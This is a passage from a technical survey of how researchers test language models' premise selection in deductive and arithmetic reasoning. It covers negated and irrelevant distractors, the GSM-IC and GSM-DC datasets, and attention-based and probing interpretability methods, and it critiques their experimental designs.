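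The word "not" can also reveal which premises are needed. In the Rex problem with D2, it occurs only in the distractor. Swapping "bright" and "not bright" in half the problems moves "not" to the proof in those problems. But D2 is a single sentence and the proof has four, so "not" still occurs in a larger share of distractors than of proof sentences. Using the matched chain from the previous section removes this overall difference because it also has four sentences. But when the answer is "yes", "not" still occurs only in the distractor chain.

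To fix that, we can negate a middle term in some problems. For example, rules 2 and 3 could become "every tumpus is not a vumpus" and "everything that is not a vumpus is bright".

| Version | Answer | "Not" in the proof | "Not" in the matched chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | no | 1 | 0 |
| Original, middle term of the proof negated | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped, middle term of the matched chain negated | no | 1 | 2 |

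If the four versions are equally common, the proof and the matched chain each contain one "not" on average, whichever answer is right. The total number of "not"s doesn't predict the answer either. The counts can't be equal within a single problem, because a negated middle term always adds two. A chain that ends in "bright" therefore has an even number and one that ends in "not bright" has an odd number. (These versions require the open-world reading. Under the closed-world reading, the matched chain in the last row would prove that Rex is bright.)

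The form of negation also needs to be balanced between the proof and the distractors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares negation by prefix, such as "un-", with negation by "not", and reports very different accuracy on content with the same meaning. If the proof uses "not bright" and the distractors use "unbright", a difference in how a model handles them may come from the wording. FLD also uses phrases such as "it is wrong that", which a count of "not" would miss.

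### How well do current models handle negation?

Bao and colleagues tested six models on 120 problems, each time telling the model which of the four readings to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the well-founded reading, where it scored 81%, mainly because it answered "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

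The open models scored only 65% to 81% on problems where all four readings agree, so some of their errors had nothing to do with choosing a reading. These models also changed their answer at least once in 54% to 67% of cases when Bao and colleagues shuffled the rules without changing their meaning, compared with 1% or less for the two strongest models. An experiment that adds negated distractors should therefore average over several rule orders. The perfect scores are for problems of one fixed size, so they don't show that the strongest models would do as well on larger ones.

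*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that negation caused little trouble for most of the best models on arguments whose rules allow exceptions. GPT-4o was one of the models that did have trouble, scoring at or below chance on three of the patterns with negation when the prompt contained no worked examples.

None of these experiments varies negation in the distractors alone. FLD's random mixture of distractor types doesn't isolate it either. A suitable comparison would add one of these two sentences to the original Rex problem:

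> Every tumpus that is also a grimpus is a vumpus.
>
> Every tumpus that is not a grimpus is a vumpus.

The two rules have the same number of words and the same connections to the proof, and neither applies to Rex under the open-world reading. As in the earlier "gorpus" comparison, a designer could add several of one kind and ask the model to list the premises it used. If it lists the negated rules more often than the others, it is probably treating "not proved" as "false".

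## What does injected irrelevant context measure?

Experimenters often add many distractors at once and measure how far accuracy falls. Accuracy may fall because the model relies on the wrong premises, because the prompt is longer, or because the needed premises are further apart. Two arithmetic datasets show the main ways to add irrelevant material. One adds a sentence to the finished text of a problem, and the other adds quantities to the graph from which the problem is built.

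### One sentence before the question

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, always just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence might give the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station, or a stranger's shoe size. Varying the sentence's topic, the name and the size of the number produces 58,052 altered problems, which make up the GSM-IC dataset.

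The added sentence plays no part in the calculation. Its closest match in the Rex problem is a disconnected fact, such as "Rex is a gorpus" if it names someone from the problem or "Sam is a gorpus" if it doesn't.

With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. As with the sister's lollipops in the Bangla problems, an added sentence did more harm when it fitted the topic, with accuracy at 63.1% compared with 80.7% for off-topic sentences. In one problem, Maria's soap lasts two months and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used the ten months in the soap calculation and answered $960 instead of $48.

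The fall from 95% to 72.4% probably overstates the effect of the added sentence. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and the prompt that scored 95% on these problems solved about 60% of a GSM8K development set. If a model's success on a problem is partly luck, almost any change to the wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Testing a harmless rewording of each problem would have shown how much of the fall came from rewording alone. The comparison between topics is safer because both kinds of sentence were added to essentially the same problems.

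They also found that the model solved only 6% of the problems no matter which sentence was added. This figure depends heavily on the number of versions. The sample has about 40 versions of each problem, so a model that made random mistakes on 5% of them would get all 40 right only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

Another weakness is that the irrelevant sentence always comes just before the question, so a model could learn to skip whatever is there. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the worked example raised accuracy to 76.8%, but that sentence was in the same place as in the test problems. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, and position can't explain that gain.

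### Adding distractors to the graph

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, add distractors before the problem has any text. Their program, GSM-DC, works in four steps:

1. It builds a *dependency graph*, in which each node is a quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. The graph has no loops, and the designer sets the number of solution steps and a maximum number of arrows.
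2. It sorts the quantities so that each comes after those it depends on, and records the ones that the answer needs. This is the *solution path*.
3. It adds quantities from outside the path. Each gets either a fixed number or a formula based on quantities already in the graph. Arrows run only forwards, so a distractor can depend on the solution but never feeds into it.
4. It turns each quantity's definition into an English sentence and shuffles the sentences.

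In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of meat markets. One distractor sets the number of seafood supermarkets to the sum of all three quantities, and another gives the number of T&T supermarkets on a different campus. (The answer is 1, because the dataset uses arithmetic modulo 5 to keep the numbers small, and 16 leaves a remainder of 1.)

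The seafood sentence is a dead end like D3, "every tumpus is a dumpus", while the sentence about the other campus is more like "Sam is a zumpus".

### How closely quantities resemble premises

The comparison with deduction is fair in several respects. A fixed number corresponds to a fact, and a formula corresponds to a rule whose conditions are the quantities it uses. The model has to work out intermediate results that the text doesn't state, and the graph records exactly which sentences the model needs.

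The main difference is that several rules can have the same conclusion, whereas a quantity normally has only one definition. A model that works backwards from the question can look up the definition of meat markets, then of Zion Markets, then of T&T supermarkets, and never has to consider a distractor, however many there are. GSM-DC therefore creates forward forks but no backward ones. An equivalent of D4 would need a second definition of meat markets that the model had to reject, which ordinary arithmetic problems don't have.

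These problems also have no equivalent of an unproved condition, a negated rule or the answer "unknown", because a model can calculate every quantity in them, including any in the distractors.

Totals in GSM-DC resemble the closed-world reading more than the Rex problem, because the prompt states that anything the problem doesn't mention doesn't exist. To find how many animals an enclosure has, a model adds up the animals of each kind the problem mentions. A sentence about newts in that enclosure would change the total, so it wouldn't be a distractor. In the Rex problem, by contrast, adding a premise can never undo a proof.

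### Right answers without selection

GSM-DC gives each written solution three scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- *Answer accuracy* is 1 if the final number is right.
- *Path accuracy* is 1 if the solution includes every needed quantity and no others.
- *Step accuracy* is 1 if every calculation is also right.

A model could get every answer right without selecting premises, by calculating every quantity it can and then reporting the one in the question. On problems with distractors, it would score 100% for answers and 0% for paths. Steady answer accuracy is therefore poor evidence of premise selection. Answer accuracy did stay relatively high as distractors increased. Yang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the strict format that models copied from the worked examples, but some of it could also be explained by unneeded calculations that don't affect the answer, or by guessing,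 since there are only five possible answers.

Path accuracy has the opposite problem, because a solution fails if it contains one unneeded line, even if nothing later depends on that line. A fairer test of reliance would trace the model's final answer back through its steps to see which sentences it used. In the Rex problem, a model that writes "Rex is a dumpus" and then proves "Rex is bright" from the right four premises would pass this test.

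### What happens as distractors increase

The first experiments tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a list of which quantities could depend on which others, which may have made selection easier.

On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both models lost 24 percentage points. Yang, Huang and colleagues call GPT-4.1's decline steeper, which is true only relative to its starting accuracy.

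They also describe the error rate E as a power law in the number of distractors m, E ∝ mᵟ. A larger exponent δ means errors grow faster as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rose from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems.

The second exponent doesn't fit the accuracies above. Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of about 1.4, which implies an exponent of 0.13. With an exponent of 0.49, 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 3.8 and bring it to 215%. The exponent might describe part of the curve, but not all of it. Distractors may well do more harm in longer problems, but comparing the accuracy curves directly would be better evidence of that.

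### Training with distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues then trained Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems with 2 to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems and tested each version of the model on new problems, including longer ones. The table gives step accuracy in percent.

| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, with distractors | 2–15 steps, without | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, without |
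|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

A shortcut explains the first row. In training problems without distractors, the answer needs every sentence, so a model can succeed by always using every sentence. This fails when the test includes distractors. In a related comparison, the model trained without distractors used the right quantities in only 41.3% of the test problems with distractors, so most of its failures came from selecting the wrong quantities.

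Even when that model used the right quantities, it made a calculation error about 13% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model trained on distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues infer that distractors also disrupt arithmetic. But this compares two different models, and a more direct test would measure how often the first model makes such errors on problems without distractors.

The result for light distractors is harder to explain. The model trained on them did worse on the longer problems than the model trained on none, even when the test had no distractors (7.1% against 17.1%). But "light" means zero distractors for problems of eleven or more steps, so the longest training problems were of the same kind for both models. The difference may be due to something other than distractors, such as chance variation between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would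 help settle this.

Hard distractors clearly protected the model against distractors in the test. They also seemed to improve results on problems without distractors, but by much less, 0.3 points on the shorter problems and 2.8 on the longer ones.

A further experiment used a second model to score partial solutions, and a search kept the most promising ones. This raised the hard-trained model's accuracy on the longer problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%. The scorer had learned to detect both irrelevant quantities and arithmetic mistakes, so better selection of relevant quantities may account for only part of the gain.

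### When longer proofs change the number of distractors

"Light" can mean zero distractors because GSM-DC caps the size of the graph, so a longer solution leaves less room for them. "Hard" means at least five distractors in a two-step problem but only at least two in a sixteen-step one. If accuracy falls as problems get longer, the fall understates the effect of length, because the longer problems have fewer distractors.

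The cap also means that some problems the table lists as "with distractors" have none. Light problems make up a third of the "with distractors" tests, and those with eleven or more steps contain no distractors. As a result, at least 12% of the shorter problems in these tests and more than a quarter of the longer ones have none.

In BoardgameQA, longer proofs can bring more distractors. Kazemi and colleagues' generator starts from the question and chooses a rule that would prove it. It does the same for each of the rule's conditions until it reaches the given facts. At any step, it may also add a rule for the opposite conclusion and build proofs of some of that rule's conditions. If the first rule has priority, the proof doesn't need this extra material.

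The number of unneeded rules can grow quickly with proof length. Suppose that every rule has one condition and that, at every step, the generator adds an opposing rule, gives the first rule priority, and builds a proof of the opposing rule's condition. A problem whose proof has d rules then has 2(2ᵈ − 1) rules in total, of which 1 is unneeded for a one-rule proof, 4 for a two-rule proof and 11 for a three-rule proof. The real generator makes these choices at random and so usually adds fewer, but a fall in accuracy on deeper problems could still come from the longer proof, the extra premises or both.

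### Controlling for length and position

Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether length alone lowers accuracy. Twenty distractor rules had lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 26 points and lengthened the prompt by 603 tokens on average. When the researchers instead appended 600 tokens of placeholder text to the problems without distractors, accuracy fell by only about one point, to 75.69%, so length by itself seems to explain little of the loss.

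Placeholder text is easy to skip, however, because it doesn't look like a rule and comes after all the premises. Zheng and colleagues shuffle their distractors in with the needed premises, which pushes the needed ones apart. If k needed premises and m distractors are in random order, the average distance from one needed premise to the next is (k + m + 1)/(k + 1) places. For Rex's four premises, that is 1 place with no distractors and 4.2 places with sixteen. Shuffling prevents a model from using a fixed position as a cue, but this distance still grows as distractors are added.

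A designer also cannot assume that padding is harmless. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tested short factual prompts, such as one about the language people speak in Argentina. Irrelevant or even random text before the prompt slightly lowered the score of the correct next word for all the models tested except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Rules like D1, "every sterpus is a rompus", are better padding because they look like the other premises. When Islam and colleagues added such rules, nine of the sixteen models they tested never fell below 95% accuracy. The lowest score was 65%, for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 64 distractors. But the correct answer to every problem was "true", so a model could score 100% by always answering "true". The benchmark also used only 20 problems for each number of distractors, so a model that scored 80% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about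 58% to 92%.

For the Rex problem, a designer could use D1-style rules to keep every context the same length. The connected distractors have the form "every tumpus is a gorpus" and the padding has the form "every sterpus is a gorpus", with a new last noun each time.

| Version | Needed premises | Connected distractors | Padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Connected distractors | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
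| Longer proof | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

The first two versions differ only in that eight sentences start with "every tumpus" instead of "every sterpus". The designer can put the four needed premises in the same places in both, for example third, eighth, thirteenth and eighteenth, and repeat the test with other places and orders. If accuracy falls, neither the prompt's length nor the position of the needed premises can be the reason. The cause could still be either the connection or the repeated word "tumpus", and the earlier "gorpus" comparison can separate these two.

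The last two versions have the same number of connected distractors but proofs of different lengths, a combination that GSM-DC's cap makes hard to arrange. The needed premises are closer together in the longer proof, which probably makes them easier to find. This comparison may therefore understate the effect of proof length.

### Results for recent reasoning models

Zheng and colleagues tested several 2026 models as well as Qwen3-32B. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 576 problems.

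| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 54.7 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 66.2 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.9 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 9.4 |

The first four rows are the most informative because they compare each model with itself. Distractors did far less harm when GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned at length. But the models may have had time to follow useless branches and come back, so this doesn't show that they selected premises better. Zheng and colleagues report that time and token use rose as they added distractors, which is compatible with the models following those branches.

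For the strongest models, the test is too easy to measure much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors rose from 2 to 7 out of 576. Longer proofs with forks in both directions would make a difference easier to detect.

Some models also solved problems with distractors that they had failed without them. GPT-5.4 did this on one problem with five distractors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can prompt deeper thinking. But they scored only one response per problem, and ran GPT, Gemini and Claude at a setting that makes responses vary at random. Some answers would probably have changed if they had run the same prompt twice, so an experimenter should first measure how often this happens.

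In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with whole documents and conversations. They took problems from eleven datasets and added a random document, a random chat history or a misleading text written for the question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84.4% to 72.0%. The one-point fall from placeholder text in Zheng and colleagues' test of one model therefore doesn't show that irrelevant text is generally harmless.

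The most harmful type of text also varies by model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.0% with no added text, 69.8% with a random document and 41.4% with a misleading text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 93.0%, 86.7% and 90.0% in the same conditions, so the random document lowered its score more than the misleading text did.

The most dramatic reported result is a relative fall of about 80% in the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with misleading texts. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, which here was 0.8% on a customer-service task. With an ordinary average, the fall is about 45%.

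Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Harder problems may both lower accuracy and lead models to reason for longer, so this result may not contradict Zheng and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps, although the two seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues avoided this confound by turning reasoning on and off for the same problems. Giving a model the same problems with several limits on reasoning length could show whether extra reasoning starts to do harm beyond some point.

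## What can attention and probes show as distractors get harder?

Steady accuracy doesn't show which premises a model relied on, so some researchers examine the model's internals to find out. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct proofs from attention weights alone. They applied their method, MechanisticProbe, to two versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ProofWriter problems. One version saw four worked examples in the prompt (few-shot), and the other was trained on the task (fine-tuned).

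They used only problems with a single recorded proof and a depth of 0 or 1. At depth 0, a given fact answers the question. At depth 1, the model has to apply one rule. For example, to answer "Is Rex a tumpus?", it needs "Rex is a wumpus" and "every wumpus is a tumpus".

The method has six steps:

1. Average the attention weights over all the heads in each layer.
2. For each statement, average the weights on its tokens, and keep the highest value that any token of the question gives it. This leaves one number per statement per layer.
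3. Drop the layers whose attention the model can do without. For few-shot LLaMA these are the top 13 of 32, so each statement keeps 19 numbers.
4. Classify each statement as useful or useless by finding the labelled statements with the most similar numbers and copying their label (a *nearest-neighbour* classifier).
5. Take the useful statements and classify each one's position in the proof in the same way.
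6. Repeat the classification with attention from a LLaMA with random weights, and rescale the result F to (F − F_random)/(1 − F_random).

F is the *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The F1 score for a label is 2T/(2T + W + M), where T counts the statements that rightly get the label, W those that wrongly get it, and M those that should have got it but didn't. After rescaling, a score of 0 is no better than an untrained network's, and 100 is perfect.

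### Accuracy falls less than the selection score

The table gives the results at depth 1 in percent. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 100% throughout.

| Statements | Accuracy, few-shot | Selection, few-shot | Position, few-shot | Selection, fine-tuned | Position, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.8 | undefined | 100 | undefined | 100 |
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 | 40.1 | 96.4 |
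| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 | 21.1 | 89.3 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 |

When a problem has only two statements, the answer depends on both, so there is nothing to select. As the number of statements rose from 4 to 24, few-shot LLaMA's accuracy fell by nine points, but its score for selecting the needed premises fell by about four fifths. The model may have relied less on those premises, or a few attention heads may have kept selecting them and averaging over all heads hid this. Or the score may have fallen only because the needed premises were a smaller share of the statements.

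The position score is less informative than it looks because, at depth 1, one needed statement is a rule and the rest are facts, so a classifier can place them by telling facts from rules. With two statements, the classifier scored perfectly before rescaling even when it used the untrained network's attention. The rescaling formula then gives 0/0, although Hou and colleagues report the score as 100.

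#### Does the model rely less on the needed premises?

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model's selection score fell from 48.1 to 17.3 without its accuracy dropping by even a point. The model might have learned a shortcut that needs less selection, but the score does not track accuracy in other cases either. At depth 0, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.7% to 100% but lowered the selection score from 57.2 to 49.1. On ARC, a set of school science questions, few-shot LLaMA had selection scores above 96 but answered only about 56% of the questions correctly.

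Hou and colleagues also drew 2,048 random groups of ProofWriter problems and compared the scores across groups. Accuracy correlated more weakly with the selection score (0.27), which bears most directly on distractors, than with the position score (0.71).

#### Rare premises lower the score

Suppose two of n statements are needed and a classifier labels every statement useless. Its F1 is 0 for the useful label and (n − 2)/(n − 1) for the useless one, so its macro-F1 is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). That is 0.33 with 4 statements and 0.48 with 24. The classifier for the untrained network also had a macro-F1 of 0.48 with 24 statements, so it did about as well as one that never finds a needed premise.

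Suppose that attention carries the same information at both sizes, and is high for 80% of the needed statements and 20% of the others. With 4 statements, most of those with high attention are needed, and a nearest-neighbour vote labels them correctly. With 24, an average problem has 1.6 needed statements with high attention and 4.4 unneeded ones, so the vote labels every statement "useless".

| What is calculated | 2 of 4 needed | 2 of 24 needed |
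|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, always answering "useless" | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Macro-F1, nearest-neighbour vote | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Macro-F1, calling every statement with high attention useful | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Chance that a needed statement outranks an unneeded one | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When rescaled with Hou and colleagues' own baselines, the nearest-neighbour row falls from 47 to about −1. The real score fell less, from 44.8 to 9.4, so rarity alone could produce a drop of that size. The drop therefore can't count as evidence that selection got worse, although the calculation doesn't prove that rarity caused it, and real attention weights vary more smoothly than in this example.

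The last row is the measure used earlier for word overlap, which is usually called *AUROC*. It doesn't depend on how rare the needed premises are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar imbalance by training its probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and reporting AUROC. It also keeps all the vectors from one question together in either the training set or the test set, because they resemble each other. For a premise probe, all the premises of one problem should be kept together in the same way.

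#### Averaging can hide a few selective heads

In a layer with 32 heads, one head could put all its attention on a needed premise and raise the layer's average attention to that premise by only about 3 percentage points. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) found that deduction may depend largely on a few heads. They used activation patching on four newer models that wrote out proofs in a symbolic format. About 3% of the heads handled the choice of premises and rules, and in Llama 3.1 8B the choice of rule depended heavily on a single head.

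This makes hidden selection plausible in LLaMA too, although LLaMA had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. It doesn't show that selection moves into fewer heads when distractors are added. Testing that would require scoring each head separately and tracking the same heads as the number of statements increases from 4 to 24.

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with only one head per layer, so there were no heads to average. Each problem had five separate two-step chains. The model received the start of one chain and had to name its end. The other four chains had the same form, much like D5, the mirror chain about Sam.

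In this experiment, attention distinguished guessing from selection. For about the first 400 training steps, the model picked one of the five chain ends at random, and the last layer spread its attention evenly over the chains. After about 800 steps, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%, and the model attended first to the middle of the right chain and then to its end.

The attention weights still didn't fully explain the model's answers. While it was guessing, the model attended to the middles of chains as much as to their ends, but it answered only with ends. The vectors it collected contained negative scores for the middle terms, which cancelled the positive ones.

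Guo and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B. Its probability of giving the right answer halved when they added one distractor chain, as it would if the model were guessing between two chains. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain, the model could handle four. A model of LLaMA's size can therefore fail to select between matching chains, so the first explanation of MechanisticProbe's falling score remains possible for few-shot LLaMA.

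### Could selection by layer 2 be word matching?

Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the first layer alone, then on the first two, and so on. Few-shot LLaMA's selection score levelled off by layer 2, while its position score kept rising until the middle layers. They conclude that the model finds the useful statements first and then reasons with them.

Word matching with the question would also level off early. In a typical depth-1 problem, every needed premise repeats a word from the question. For "Is Rex a tumpus?", the fact repeats "Rex" and the rule repeats "tumpus". A layer can attend to earlier copies of a word without performing any deduction. Hou and colleagues averaged over each statement's tokens because taking the highest weight couldn't distinguish statements with many words in common, which fits this explanation.

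Word matching would also make the score fall as statements are added. If a quarter of the distractors share a word with the question, a classifier that labels every statement sharing a word with the question as useful has a macro-F1 of 0.87 with 4 statements and 0.64 with 24.

Two distractors would make a better test of the depth-1 problem:

> Rex is a gorpus. Every lorpus is a tumpus.

Harder distractors repeat the same words from the question as the needed pair of premises does. If the probe can no longer separate needed from unneeded premises at layer 2, it was probably detecting words shared with the question. If it still can, the model at least represents that "wumpus" occurs in both needed premises, although counting repeated nouns would be enough for that.

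Longer proofs are a stronger test. Two of the rules in the full Rex proof share no word with the question. With the matched chain from the section on shared words, word matching has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

Hou and colleagues left out longer proofs, about 30% of the data, because the order of reasoning becomes ambiguous. A model could apply the first rule to the fact, or combine two rules and apply the result. Both orders use the same premises, so the ambiguity affects the position score but not the selection labels, and the selection test could have included these problems.

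A longer proof is also harder for a model to work out by layer 2. The mechanism that Guo and colleagues found copies neighbouring terms in one layer and then follows one link per layer, so Rex's four links would take five layers. Even if the distance covered doubled with each layer, as in the graph-search models described earlier, four links would take about three layers. If all four needed premises stood out from the matched chain by layer 2, the designer should look for a cue that still differs between the two chains.

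Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that premise selection happens in later layers. In their models, early heads read the facts and rules, middle-layer heads matched rule conditions to proved statements, and later layers selected the premise and rule. LLaMA may have been looking up relevant words at layer 2 and selecting premises later.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Hou and colleagues tested robustness by changing one unneeded statement in each problem to "That … is false", which was meant to leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy dropped by around 10% where the position score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. They take this as evidence that the model's predictions are more reliable when its attention reflects the proof.

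The result concerns the position score, so it provides little evidence about selection. The rise in accuracy is also odd, because changing an irrelevant statement shouldn't help a model that doesn't use it. Negation might help by removing a wrong branch. Changing D3 to "That every tumpus is a dumpus is false" removes the fork at "tumpus", whereas negating D1 doesn't remove a fork. Negating the two kinds of distractor separately would show whether this contributes to the rise.

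They also ran a causal test, but on a different task and model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, then switched off attention heads. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank, but hardly changed when they removed 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions in the list.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 used rank-sensitive attention to rank numbers, but it doesn't show that LLaMA selected premises in a deduction problem using the attention that MechanisticProbe detected. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention weights as useful for forming hypotheses, which then need a test such as switching off heads. Hou and colleagues did not run such a test on LLaMA's premise selection.

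### Query-key alignment

Instead of averaging over heads, one can look for the single head that best predicts the answer. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, did this for models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector from one token with a *key* vector from another. Their score for an answer a and a statement s is the product

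S(a) = q_a · k_s

where q_a is the query at the word "true" or "false" and k_s is the key at the end of the statement being judged. The head's verdict is whichever answer has the higher score.

Attention heads were chosen using 600 problems from PrOntoQA-OOD, an extension of PrOntoQA, with equal numbers of true and false answers. The best one was then used to answer a separate set. Each problem also had a copy with the statement and the answer negated, so a head couldn't succeed just by checking whether the statement contained "not".

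The table gives accuracy in percent on problems that need one rule application. "Model" means choosing the answer word to which the model assigns higher probability.

| Model | Head, 1 distractor | Head, 5 distractors | Model, 1 distractor | Model, 5 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 87.3 | 85.0 | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3 | 77.0 | 96.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 94.5 | 85.4 | 96.0 | 78.4 |
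| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 94.3 | 99.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.7 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 89.3 |

For these five models, the chosen heads lost less accuracy than the models' own answers did. Some of this advantage comes from the setup, because the head had 600 labelled problems to help it and the model had none. Tulchinskii and colleagues also chose a new head for each condition, so the head in the five-distractor column may differ from the one in the one-distractor column. A fairer comparison would use the same 600 problems to adjust the model's threshold between "true" and "false", and would keep one head throughout. (The table shows five of the eleven models tested. It leaves out Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B because some of their results for added distractors exactly match those for longer proofs, which is probably a copying error.)

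#### Uneven transfer

If a head checks whether a statement follows, it should also do so on other datasets. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested five of the chosen heads from each model on two more datasets. One head in Qwen2.5 1.5B scored between 71% and 80% on PARARULE Plus, where the model itself scored about 63%. But the same head scored 24% on one-step problems from an extended version of Multi-LogiEval.

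An accuracy of 24% on questions with two possible answers is far from random, because reversing the head's answers would make it right 76% of the time. The head's score evidently contains information about the answer on both datasets, but a high value for "true" means different things on each. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the change from true/false to yes/no questions may explain the weaker results on Multi-LogiEval. That can't be the whole reason, because a head in the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of only 24% to 34% on PARARULE Plus, which also uses "true" and "false".

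#### Are these heads "reasoning checkpoints"?

The evidence doesn't show that the model's reasoning passes through the chosen heads, although Tulchinskii and colleagues call them "reasoning checkpoints". With five distractors, Qwen2.5 32B's chosen head was right 94.3% of the time and the model 75.2%, so in at least 19% of the problems the head was right and the model was wrong.

Timing is also a problem, because a left-to-right model chooses its answer just before the word "true" or "false" appears. If that word follows the statement, as in the prompts shown, its query vector is computed too late to affect the choice. The key at the end of the statement is computed in time, so the model could use the information there in some other way, but the score can't show that it does.

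The formula's main limitation for studying premise selection is that it compares the statement with an answer, not with any premise. In the Rex problem, a high score for "true" could reflect the whole proof or just polarity copying, which only requires finding "every vumpus is bright". Whether the distractors block that shortcut depends on their content, but Tulchinskii and colleagues vary only their number.

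One could delete the premises one at a time and recalculate the score to see which premises affect it. If the head tracks the proof, deleting any of the four needed premises should lower the score for "true" relative to "false", and deleting a distractor should leave it about the same. Using the matched chain as the distractor would rule out most of the simpler cues as explanations.

### Training on one distractor and testing on another

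Probes on a model's internal vectors can give more direct evidence about premises. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Using probes, they could identify which quantities the answer needed before the model wrote any of its solution. The model also almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity.

The *Physics of LM* slides report that when the model did calculate an unnecessary quantity, its internal vectors had often marked that quantity as necessary beforehand. A probe that predicts the model's mistakes is better evidence of the model's internal information than one that is only accurate, because a probe that had only picked up a cue in the text would not be expected to predict them.

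Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that the training and test problems are extremely unnatural. This is a serious problem for conclusions about ordinary maths problems, but less so for a study of deduction with invented nouns. It matters more here that each quantity has only one definition, as in GSM-DC, so a model can avoid the distractors just by working backwards from the question.

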